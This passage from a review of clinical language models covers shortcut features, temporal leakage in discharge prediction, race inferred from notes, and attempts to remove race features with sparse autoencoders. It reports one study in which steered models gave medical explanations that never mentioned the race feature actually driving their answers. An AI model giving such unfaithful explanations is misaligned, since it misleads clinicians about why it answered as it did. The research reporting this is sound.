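CAST raised AUROC in all four ClinicalBERT comparisons but in only one of the four with Clinical-Longformer. Four of the five gains were statistically significant. The Clinical-Longformer drop from 0.867 to 0.864 was small but also statistically significant by the same test.

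In the setting with the largest gain, deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well as CAST. Mu and Chen also tried four other autoencoder sizes and sparsity levels there, which gave AUROCs of 0.850 to 0.854, slightly below deletion's 0.855. But deletion did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the other three settings, so CAST with a TopK autoencoder did better overall. Each result comes from a single training run with the same random seed. The significance tests account for the choice of test notes but not for variation between training runs.

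AUPRC is more informative here because only about 3.6% of the patients died. CAST raised it from 0.231 to 0.246 in the setting with the largest AUROC gain, but none of the eight comparisons showed a significant improvement.

Mu and Chen emphasise that CAST improved calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual death rates. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. In the best case, CAST lowered it from 0.082 to 0.051. But assigning every patient a risk of 3.6% would score about 0.035 (0.036 × 0.964), better than any of the models. The training procedure counted each death roughly 26 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes predicted risks far too high. CAST reduced the overestimates, but a hospital would still need to recalibrate the model before showing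 anyone its probabilities.

An ablation gives some evidence that the choice of features matters. With ClinicalBERT, suppressing artefact features improved AUPRC and F1, while suppressing the same number of features related to death made both worse. The second result is unsurprising, so a better control would be to suppress an equal number of randomly chosen features unrelated to death, because suppressing almost any of these might act as mild regularisation.

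### What remained in the model

After suppression, the features with the largest attributions included palliative care and independent walking, which is reassuring. They also included "discharge mentions", which lowered the log odds of death by 0.18, as much as palliative care raised them. The next section covers the separate problem with words that indicate a discharge.

Some of the other top features look doubtful when read alongside their example passages. A feature for a "soft" abdomen, a normal finding on examination, raised the log odds of death by 0.21, more than palliative care did. Mu and Chen include it in an appendix but not in their main list of top features. The main list includes "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, at 0.15. Its example passage reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" and continues with drainage, which sounds like standard advice to surgical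 patients on when to call the doctor. If so, the model was using template text that had been given a medical label. Another feature fires on the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure" and lowers the predicted risk. It was labelled as clinical, so it stayed in the model.

The suppression list also includes a feature that carries useful information. It fires on ticked boxes, as in "( x ) yes - no", after a question about whether staff had considered certain services. The brackets are formatting, but the tick records the answer. Three of the eight published examples of suppressed features respond to the bracketed placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC-III. MIMIC-IV uses three underscores instead, so subtracting these features probably did little for a model trained on MIMIC-IV notes.

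The list may also depend on the particular autoencoder. Most features did not recur across random seeds in the model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied, so another training run of CAST could produce a noticeably different list, even if it removed much the same information. Comparing lists from several runs would show which artefacts the method finds reliably.

Mu and Chen also tested their models on 42,548 discharge notes from MIMIC-III without further training. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, the best CAST variant raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.842, but for Clinical-Longformer at layer 8, every variant scored slightly below the 0.850 of ordinary fine-tuning. The MIMIC-III notes are older, use different templates and come from an earlier record system, but they are from the same Boston hospital as the training notes. The two databases also overlap between 2008 and 2012, so some stays may be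 in both the training and the test data. Mu and Chen say that this is not a test of distribution shift, and they leave testing at other institutions and having clinicians review the labels to future work.

To test CAST without a second hospital, researchers could first resample the MIMIC notes by ward or service so that the one with the highest death rate in training has the lowest in testing, as Tan and colleagues did with their sources. If CAST removes shortcuts, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning should grow as the training and test rates move further apart. Researchers could also train a new probe to identify the service from the hidden states after the subtraction. If the probe succeeds, the upper layers can still learn which service wrote the note, even without the line breaks and placeholders.

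## Notes that reveal the outcome

One of the features that remained in Mu and Chen's model responds to mentions of discharge and lowers the predicted risk of death. This makes medical sense because doctors send patients home when they judge them well enough to leave. The model also runs on discharge notes, after the doctor has made that decision. In a model that predicts who will go home tomorrow, a mention of discharge could reveal the outcome.

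Temporal leakage occurs when the input contains information that someone wrote after, or because of, the outcome or decision to be predicted. In the two-hospital example, the template line predicted heart failure only because one hospital used it more often. A phrase like "home tomorrow" has a different origin:

patient's condition → doctor's decision → discharge, and doctor's decision → wording of the note.

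This phrase predicts discharge within each hospital and would probably do so at a new one, so balancing the data by source or testing at another hospital would not expose the model's reliance on it. The prediction is accurate, but the doctor who receives it has already made the discharge decision.

### Events, plans and expectations

The clearest cases involve records that did not exist at the time of the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital using only the ICD codes from the same stay, which coders finalise after the stay ends. A logistic regression on MIMIC-IV reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published MIMIC models that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 used such codes.

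Notes can also arrive too late. In Craig and colleagues' study, clinicians wrote 40% of discharge notes after the patient had left. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) partly addresses this problem by keeping only the sections of a discharge summary that describe what staff knew at admission, such as the main complaint and medical history. But the person who wrote the summary knew how the stay had ended, which may have influenced what they included in the history.

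Other notes are available before the prediction is made but state a plan, such as the record of a meeting where the family agreed to withdraw life support. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) warn in *From Sentiment to Signal* that mentions of comfort care or treatment limits likewise follow from "a decision already taken".

Clinicians may also record what they expect to happen without having made a decision. These expectations can be informative. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which physicians predicted death within six months with a c-statistic of 0.76, or 0.90 when they felt confident. In another study, adding nurses' worry to an early warning score raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. Worry recorded in a note therefore gives a model real information about the patient, but only when a nurse has already noticed something.

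Clinicians' judgements can also enter a model through their actions. For example, a charge for a test can reveal a doctor's suspicion even without the result. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, including charges from the first day. Without notes, vital signs or test results, the models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission.

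*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "leakage" only for information that is unavailable when the model runs. It treats reliance on clinicians' existing judgement as a separate problem, because whether that reliance matters depends on the model's purpose.

| What the note records | Example | Planning tomorrow's beds | Alerting staff to something they have missed |
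|---|---|---|---|
| An event | "Discharged home with daughter" | Unusable, not yet written | Unusable, not yet written |
| A plan | "Anticipate discharge tomorrow" | Legitimate | Not legitimate, staff already know |
| An expectation | "Recovering faster than expected" | Legitimate | Only if the model also works without it |

A discharge plan written in the notes is excellent evidence for a bed manager who wants to know how many beds will be free, although a keyword search might find it just as well. But a model that repeats a surgeon's own plan doesn't help the surgeon decide whether a patient is ready to leave, and the surgeon could mistake the prediction for a second opinion.

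### Discharge after spine surgery

Cho, Sutari and colleagues tried to remove stated plans from a model in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (November 2026). The paper covers 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one academic hospital, including 438 in which the patient went home the day after the operation. The team fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on clinical text, to predict these next-day discharges from notes written beforehand.

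They then calculated an attribution for each token with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. If *p*(*S*) is the predicted probability when the model receives only the tokens in a set *S*, the attribution of token *i* is

φᵢ = average of [*p*(*S* with *i*) − *p*(*S*)],

where *S* contains the tokens that come before *i* in a random ordering, and the average covers many orderings. If adding "tomorrow" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6 in one ordering and from 0.5 to 0.6 in another, its average attribution is 0.2.

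The tokens that contributed most to predictions of next-day discharge included "discharge", "dc" and words indicating that the patient would leave soon, such as "tomorrow". Filtering notes by timestamp had not removed these tokens because surgeons had written them before the patient left. The team masked tokens that had a very high average attribution and were on a list of discharge terms drawn up in advance, then retrained the same model on the masked notes.

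| Input to the model | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, before masking | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Notes, after masking | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Structured data, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.061 |
| Structured data, random forest | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Structured data, LightGBM | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

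Precision is the share of flagged patients who went home the next day, and recall is the share of next-day discharges that the model flagged. After masking, the model predicted discharge less often but more reliably, and its probabilities were closer to the outcomes. It did not rank patients better. With only a few hundred test patients, the AUROC difference of 0.03 could be due to chance.

Cho and colleagues interpret the more cautious predictions as a sign that the model relies less on discharge language. But they masked only the training notes, so other explanations are possible. If masks were more common in the notes of patients who went home the next day, the model could have learned to treat the mask itself as a sign of discharge. It would then have predicted fewer discharges on the test notes, which contained no masks, and this would also lower recall.

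Masks can act as cues. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), text classifiers identified the diagnosis from 49.1% of patient summaries. Replacing diagnosis terms with a placeholder raised this to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders still showed where and how often the diagnosis appeared. Deleting the terms instead left it almost unchanged, at 49.5%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they did not test the effect of masking random words.

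The fixed list limits what the audit can find. If "ride arranged for morning" had a high attribution but was not on the list, it would stay in the notes. A model can also infer a masked word from its context. In the team's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow", so the sentence still indicates that the patient will probably go home. BERT models learn partly by guessing masked words, so this one is particularly easy for them to fill in.

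The choice of notes may have created another cue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who stayed a week would still have several days of notes. A mention of "postoperative day 2" would then rule out a next-day discharge. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common version of this mistake, in which records of patients with the outcome stop at the event while everyone else's cover the full stay. The team's paper elsewhere describes all its inputs as notes from the day of surgery, so they may have dropped the later ones. Using the same cut-off hour on the day of surgery for every patient would remove the doubt.

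### The February study

The same team had published *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) in February. That paper is not independent evidence, because its training, validation and test sets of 1,251, 313 and 392 patients add up to 1,956, and its results for the notes model before and after masking match those in the November paper.

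The February study also tested models that combined notes with structured data, using 627 structured inputs and up to 10,000 inputs for words and word pairs per patient. On the validation set, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 0.82. After masking based on attributions, its AUROC was 0.91 but its recall was zero, because it no longer gave any patient who went home the next day a probability above 0.5. Since AUROC depends only on ranking, the team reasonably suggests that a different threshold could restore some recall.

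The team attributes the collapse to the masking, but the two results do not seem to come from the same mix of patients. If a model predicts a longer stay for everyone, its accuracy equals the share of patients who stayed longer. That share was 0.96 after masking, so only about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% (70 of 313) before. This drop alone could push the predicted probabilities below 0.5. It would also explain much of the fall in the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02, since predicting 4% for everyone would score 0.038. The team describes using rules to remove discharge terms from the notes before training any of the combined models, so the second round of masking may have had little left to remove.

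The structured-data results raise a similar doubt. If 22% of patients went home the next day, LightGBM's precision and recall imply that about 15% of its yes-or-no predictions were wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the Brier score, which is the average squared error, must be at least 0.037 even if the model were completely certain of every correct prediction. The reported 0.042 is implausibly close to that minimum, so the high AUROC may come from a different mix of patients. Procedure codes and demographic data contributed most to these predictions. The type of operation is a sensible predictor of length of stay, but an auditor should still check when staff entered the codes, as Ramadan and colleagues recommend for any input.

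### Moving the cut-off earlier

An auditor can look for leakage without a word list by moving the cut-off time earlier. The auditor deletes everything that entered the record after the new cut-off, retrains the model, and compares its accuracy and each feature's contribution with the original results. Both models should predict the same outcome and, as far as possible, use the same patients.

Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, tested the effect of leaving out diagnosis codes from the months before the cancer was diagnosed, using data from 6.2 million Danish patients. The AUROC for cancer within three years was 0.879 with all codes, 0.843 without those from the last three months before diagnosis, 0.829 without the last six months and 0.827 without the last twelve. In the model trained on all codes, jaundice and weight loss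 were among the largest contributors to the prediction shortly before diagnosis, while diabetes contributed more earlier on. Jaundice is a sign of the disease, but a doctor who saw it would probably already be investigating.

*Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs' clinical notes* (Schut, Luik and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on free text from Dutch general practices. Moving the cut-off from two to six months before diagnosis did not significantly change the AUROC, which was 0.88 at five months. This suggests that the model did not depend on notes from just before the diagnosis. However, notes for patients without cancer ended a month before their last visit, so the two groups again had different cut-offs.

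Results differed widely between two versions of a commercial sepsis model made by the software company Epic. According to Yang and colleagues, the early version had an AUROC of 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when the test also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. For the updated version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 across four health systems, and 0.80–0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

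The drop in accuracy from an earlier cut-off does not measure leakage exactly, because the cut-off also changes how far ahead the model has to predict and often which patients qualify. It can also remove real signs of illness. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore recommend reporting results with and without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, and checking individual notes for decisions.

Suppose an auditor tests a spine-surgery model at three cut-off times on the day of the operation. This invented table shows each feature's average contribution to the log odds of next-day discharge among patients who went home the next day.

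| Feature | Notes up to 07:00 | Notes up to 14:00 | Notes up to 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Home tomorrow" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Walked with physiotherapist | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Operation on a single disc | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Two features, the phrase "home tomorrow" and mentions of walking, lose almost all their predictive value when the cut-off for notes moves from evening back to morning. "Home tomorrow" states a decision, while walking is an observation that could support one, and the auditor has to read the passages to see this difference. The auditor can then rerun the evening model on patients whose notes contain no discharge plan. If walking still helps predict who goes home, the feature probably reflects recovery. If it doesn't, the physiotherapist may have visited mainly patients the surgeon already intended to discharge.

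## Race inferred from notes

Moving the cut-off earlier removes information that entered the record too late, but from the first day the notes also contain information about who the patient is. A model can infer a patient's race from notes that never state it, because illnesses, family details, languages and the writer's choice of words all vary in frequency between racial groups. A model that learns from past decisions can then treat Black and White patients differently even though race is not among its inputs.

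### Nursing notes with race removed

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, measured how well models infer race from nursing notes at two hospitals. They used 668,768 notes about 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and about 3.6 million notes about 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Hospital records listed each patient's self-reported race as Black or White. To redact the notes, the team trained a logistic regression to predict race from single words, read its most predictive words, and deleted every term that states race ("African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White"). The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so the team also deleted area codes, hospitals and neighbourhoods that hinted at race, such as Harlem.

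The researchers then pooled all the notes from each patient's stay and trained new models on the remaining words. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia, and its AUROC stayed above 0.7 in every illness group and hospital unit they checked. Deleting the 25 most predictive remaining words for each race lowered the MIMIC-III AUROC only to 0.73, so a longer list of banned words would not stop models from inferring race.

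Some of the predictive words name illnesses. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. "Mongolian" did too, almost certainly because of "Mongolian spot", an old name for a birthmark common in babies with darker skin. About a fifth of the MIMIC-III patients were newborns. Other words concern language and religion. "Russian" and "kosher" pointed to White patients at Columbia, and "Baptist" to Black patients.

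The words "reddened", "bruising" and "pale" were predictive of White patients, although Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason why these signs should be rarer in Black patients. They suspect that staff miss these signs on darker skin, but acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from the notes alone.

Nurses also wrote differently about the families of Black and White patients. Among married women in MIMIC-III, "husband" appeared in the notes of 50% of Black patients and 64% of White patients, while "family members" appeared for 22% and 14%. Marriage rates can't explain these differences because all the women were married, but how long they stayed or how often their husbands visited could. "Very difficult" appeared for 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. Some uses of "difficult" are objective, such as "difficult stick", which means the patient's veins are hard to reach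 with a needle. "Demanding" is harder to defend, and at Columbia it appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

### What a physician can see

Adam and colleagues asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. They said they had "some idea" for 43 answers, and only 40% of those were right.

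The test's design weakens this evidence of a gap between models and physicians. The team chose notes so that their model was right on four, wrong on four and uncertain on two, which is about as good as guessing. The physicians did no worse than the model on these notes. They also saw only one note per patient, whereas the AUROC of 0.83 was based on an average of 24 notes per patient.

The result still matters for feature audits, because a reviewer usually sees even less than a full note. Suppose a readmission model has a feature whose top passages include "husband at bedside" and "husband updated by phone". A clinician names it "spouse involved in care", considers it relevant and expects it to lower the risk. The clinician may be right about all of this, but the passages don't show that the feature fires more often for White married women than for Black married women. A better description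 or a second rater would not reveal the difference, since the description is already accurate. The reviewer needs each patient's recorded race to compare how often the feature fires in each group among patients with similar illnesses and family circumstances.

### From biased decisions to biased recommendations

Race can influence both the wording of a note and its label, as the hospital did in the heart-failure example. Adam and colleagues simulated this by pairing real MIMIC-III notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment, and then marked eligible White patients as treated more often than eligible Black patients. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

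When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3. A difference of 30 points led to a gap of nearly 10. The gap shrinks because the notes reveal race imperfectly. For example, suppose that doctors treat 80% of eligible White patients and 50% of eligible Black patients, that the groups are equally large, and that one phrase appears in 70% of Black patients' notes and 30% of White patients' notes. A model that reads only this phrase predicts

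with the phrase: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.59,
without it: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.71.

The model's average prediction is then 0.63 for Black patients and 0.67 for White patients, so a single phrase produces a gap of about 5 points. A model that uses thousands of words can reproduce more of the original 30-point gap.

### A race feature in two language models

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race among the features of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer, and ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries of Black and White adults through the middle layer of each model. For each summary, they recorded every feature's highest activation on any token. They then trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values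 and selected the feature with the largest weight.

In both models, this was a feature for mentions of African-American ethnicity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Ahsan and Wallace point out that only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the task is not as trivial as finding the word. But a few mentions can go a long way when one group is small. A signal that is either present or absent has an AUROC of

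½ + ½ × (share of Black patients with it − share of White patients with it).

About 9% of the MIMIC-III adults in Adam and colleagues' study were Black. If the same held here and every mention of race concerned a Black patient, 48% of Black patients' summaries would mention race, and the mentions alone would give an AUROC of 0.74. The real figure is presumably lower, since some notes call patients Caucasian. Repeating the test on summaries that never mention race would show how much the feature picks up from other text.

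The other strong predictors are less obviously related to race. In the larger model, they included features for family relationships and for patients whom staff described as "interactive". The family relationship features recall the difference in the nursing notes involving "husband" and "family members".

### Labels that had to change for clinical text

Ahsan and Wallace could not rely on the existing feature descriptions, which came from general text. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and its examples from general text included advice that computer drives "should be replaced". In discharge summaries, it fired on aortic and mitral valve replacements and on tube changes. A feature labelled as highway development fired on words such as "bypass", and its new description concerned dialysis and blood flow. Another, labelled as keeping goods in stock, concerned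 scheduling, communication and discharge in the notes.

A language model wrote the new descriptions after reading, for each feature, ten passages from discharge summaries that strongly activated it and ten that did not. The team then scored the descriptions with Paulo and colleagues' detection test. The old label for the valve feature is partly right, because the feature seems to respond to replacing a part, whether in a machine or a heart. But a reviewer searching the list for heart surgery would miss it, and one who saw "vehicle repairs" might dismiss it as noise.

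Reading clinical passages also showed that the race feature fired on more than "Black" and "African-American". It fired on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. It also fired on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma.

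They interpret these activations as problematic associations between race and stigmatised topics, but some may instead carry over from an earlier mention of race. A token's hidden state includes information from earlier in the note, so if a summary begins "42-year-old African-American man", the feature may still be active when the model reaches "cocaine". Running the model on the same sentence about cocaine with and without the opening description would separate the two explanations.

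### Steering towards belligerence

Ahsan and Wallace used steering to test whether the feature affects the model's output. The models read 500 hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-IV and answered whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the race feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for White patients changed the share by −0.01 and 0.09, respectively, even though the models then described most or all of the patients as White.

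These results show that the feature can change the answer, but they overstate the effect of race alone. The team chose the steering strength on separate summaries by dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how garbled the text had become, which favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers. The feature also fires on mentions of gunshot wounds and police altercations, so raising it may directly add the idea of violence as well as change the patient's apparent race. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect. The candidate features in the middle layer also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell", so the team found none suitable and had to use a later layer.

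The models explained each answer, but none of the steered models' explanations mentioned race. In one example, the unsteered model found no sign of risk, while the steered model answered "yes" and cited the patient's stress and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace call this unfaithful reasoning. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, then answer, then explain, so each explanation justified an answer already given rather than leading to it. The explanations would still mislead a clinician, because they give medical reasons for a change that the experimenters caused by raising the race feature.

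### Removing the race feature

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the race feature to zero. In the first test, the models wrote short fictional stories about patients with a given condition, and the team counted how many of the patients were Black. For comparison, they told the unmodified models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, before | With the instruction | Without the race feature |
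|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, while the instruction lowered it by 18. The test favours removal because the team chose conditions on which the feature activates strongly. They also replaced the whole hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so some of the change may come from reconstruction errors. A lower share is not always more accurate. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so the right target is the actual share of patients, not zero or an even split.

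The second test used more realistic tasks. The models read hospital-course summaries and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions, or read a case from a collection called Q-Pain and decided whether to offer pain medication. Each case came in two versions, one describing the patient as Black and the other as White. The Q-Pain versions also used different names. The table shows the average difference between the versions as an odds ratio, where 1 means that race made no difference.

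| Task | Model | Odds of "yes", Black relative to White | After removing race features | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 1.16 | No change | Gap reversed |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 1.20 | Slightly smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| Pain medication | 2B | 1.19 | No change | Smaller gap |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 1.67 | Slightly smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| Pain medication | 9B | 0.82 | No change | Smaller gap |

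The larger model was less likely to offer Black patients pain medication, while the smaller one was more likely to. This time the team removed every feature they could link to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. Removing them made almost no difference, and neither did removing race features in five layers at once. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five cases.

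### Why removal fails

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a longer task spreads race over many features and mixes it with clinical concepts. Earlier results from Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, are consistent with this. In OLMo-7B, another open model, they could change a fictional patient's gender by overwriting activations in a single middle layer. The same method changed race only partly, and it worked best when they overwrote several layers together.

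*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar result for mortgage decisions. Steering showed that information about race influenced the model's decisions, but a search through about 16,000 SAE features found none for race, so an auditor who relied only on that search would have missed this influence. The model may spread the information over many features instead of one.

Stand-ins for race may also involve different parts of a model than direct mentions do. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared the two in three open models, using sentences from MIMIC-III. Some sentences stated race, as in "42 yo AA female", and others implied it through a language or country of origin. Probes trained on direct mentions pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian", and those trained on indirect mentions pointed to places such as Haiti and Vietnam. For White patients, the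 indirect probes pointed to Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these sentences. This stand-in reflects the population of one Boston hospital and could be a poor indicator of race elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess race from the indirect sentences. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons linked to direct mentions corrected about 80% of these errors, while neurons linked to indirect mentions had less influence, even when they were more active. The team tested these changes only on race guesses, so the results do not show whether the same neurons bias diagnoses or treatment decisions.

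Training a model not to encode race has similar limits. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries of hospital stays, with a second objective that discouraged it from encoding race in the hidden state of the last token before the summary. A probe choosing among five groups, where guessing gives 20%, recovered race from that state only 20.3% of the time, but reached about 32% when it used the average of the hidden states over the whole prompt. Strengthening the second objective and training for longer did not help. At the strongest setting, a score for overlap with the clinicians' own summaries fell from 14.9 to 7.2, while the probe's accuracy on the last token ended at 22.8%, about the same as without the second objective. A text classifier identified the recorded group from 29.8% of the clinicians' summaries, so even these contained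 some information about race.

The MIMIC notes behind most of these results are de-identified, so they omit patients' names, which are among the strongest clues to race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that language models could use names from Florida and North Carolina voter files to identify voters' self-reported race with up to 84.7% accuracy. A model run on a hospital's own notes with names left in should therefore infer race more easily than the MIMIC studies suggest.

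### Gender and stigmatising language

Gender is usually obvious from a note, so the main concern is whether it changes answers that should not depend on it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed any of 16 diseases, such as diabetes and hypertension. Changing one gender word in the prompt altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. However, the team left the note unchanged, so one of the two versions of each prompt could contradict it. Some of the changed answers may be due to this contradiction.

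Sakib and colleagues' method corrects the model's answers without requiring anyone to know that gender is the problem. It checks which answer each layer of the model favours. If the preference strengthens from an early layer to the last, the method reinforces it, and if a preference for "yes" fails to strengthen, the method pushes against it. If the layers favour different answers, it leaves the model's answer unchanged. The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. When Sakib and colleagues corrected every note instead of selected ones, the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

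A model can also pass a test that swaps race or gender and still respond to how clinicians write about patients. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition). The study varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, and separately replaced neutral wording with wording that expressed doubt, blame or insult, while keeping the vital signs and test results the same. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

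The loaded wording shifted the models' recommendations towards less intensive treatment and had a far larger effect than any demographic detail. A single such sentence caused a significant change. Longer reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and having the models first rewrite the case in neutral language helped less. Since "demanding" and similar words appear more often in Black patients' notes, a model that ignores stated race could still recommend less treatment for Black patients. Huang and colleagues used invented cases, so the size of this effect on real notes is unknown.

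### When race-linked information belongs in a prediction

Ahsan and Wallace argue against removing everything that correlates with race, because doing so would enforce demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. A model can meet that requirement only by ignoring real differences in illness. If a disease affects 20 of every 100 patients in one group and 10 of every 100 in another, a perfect model flags exactly those patients. If it had to flag 15 of every 100 in each group, it would miss five sick patients in the first and flag five healthy ones in the second.

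Ahsan and colleagues would remove race only where it is irrelevant to the task. When a model searches one patient's notes for evidence of fibroids, the answer should depend on that patient's symptoms and scans, not on how common fibroids are among Black women. The same statistic could reasonably help decide whom to screen when nothing else is known. This distinction is harder to make for depression. Ahsan and colleagues found that OLMo-7B judged patients with anxiety to be at risk of depression 8.25 percentage points more often when they made it treat the patient as Black instead of White, and 3.5 points more often for women than for men. They cite research showing that doctors diagnose depression more often in both groups. The model may be reproducing a real difference in risk, a difference in who receives the diagnosis, or a stereotype, and researchers cannot tell which from its activations.

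Removing words that stand in for race can also remove other information, depending on what else those words convey. The last column of this table gives a judgement about each kind of word, not an experimental result.

| Words in the notes | More common for | Possible reason | What a model loses without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sickle", "asthma" | Black patients | More frequent illness | Diagnoses it needs |
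| "Russian" | White patients | Language and origin | Signs that a patient needs an interpreter |
| "Husband" | White married women | Visits, or nurses' habits | Evidence of help at home |
| "Demanding" | Black patients | The writer's attitude | Probably little |
| "Bruising", "reddened" | White patients | Signs are easier to see on light skin | Evidence of bleeding and pressure injuries |

A hospital can look for harm by comparing the model's errors between groups. For instance, among patients who returned within a month, the model should flag similar shares of Black and White patients. This check works only if the label accurately measures what it stands for. Adam and colleagues cite an algorithm that referred too few Black patients to a care programme because it used past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Likewise, a model that learns from past prescriptions for pain could predict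 those prescriptions equally well in both groups and still repeat the undertreatment of Black patients.

Words about skin are the hardest case, because a feature based on them may be medically sound and still work less well for one group. If nurses overlook bruises on darker skin, a feature for bruising will help detect bleeding in White patients but miss it in some Black patients. Removing the feature would make bleeding harder to detect in White patients without helping the Black patients whose bruises were never recorded.

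## What hospitals and researchers can learn from the features

If a feature for bruising works less well for Black patients, the hospital also has reason to investigate whether its nurses are missing bruises on darker skin. Craig and colleagues suggested in 2017 that hospitals could study learned features for administrative purposes, but did not try it.

What hospitals and researchers can learn from a feature depends on where its pattern comes from. Some patterns reflect patients' health, as when signs of liver cirrhosis precede liver cancer. Others reflect how staff treat patients and write about them, so hospitals can learn about their documentation even from a shortcut that makes a prediction model unreliable. A few reflect only the model, like the "lapse feature" that fired on two unrelated kinds of prolapse.

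### Notes by tired doctors

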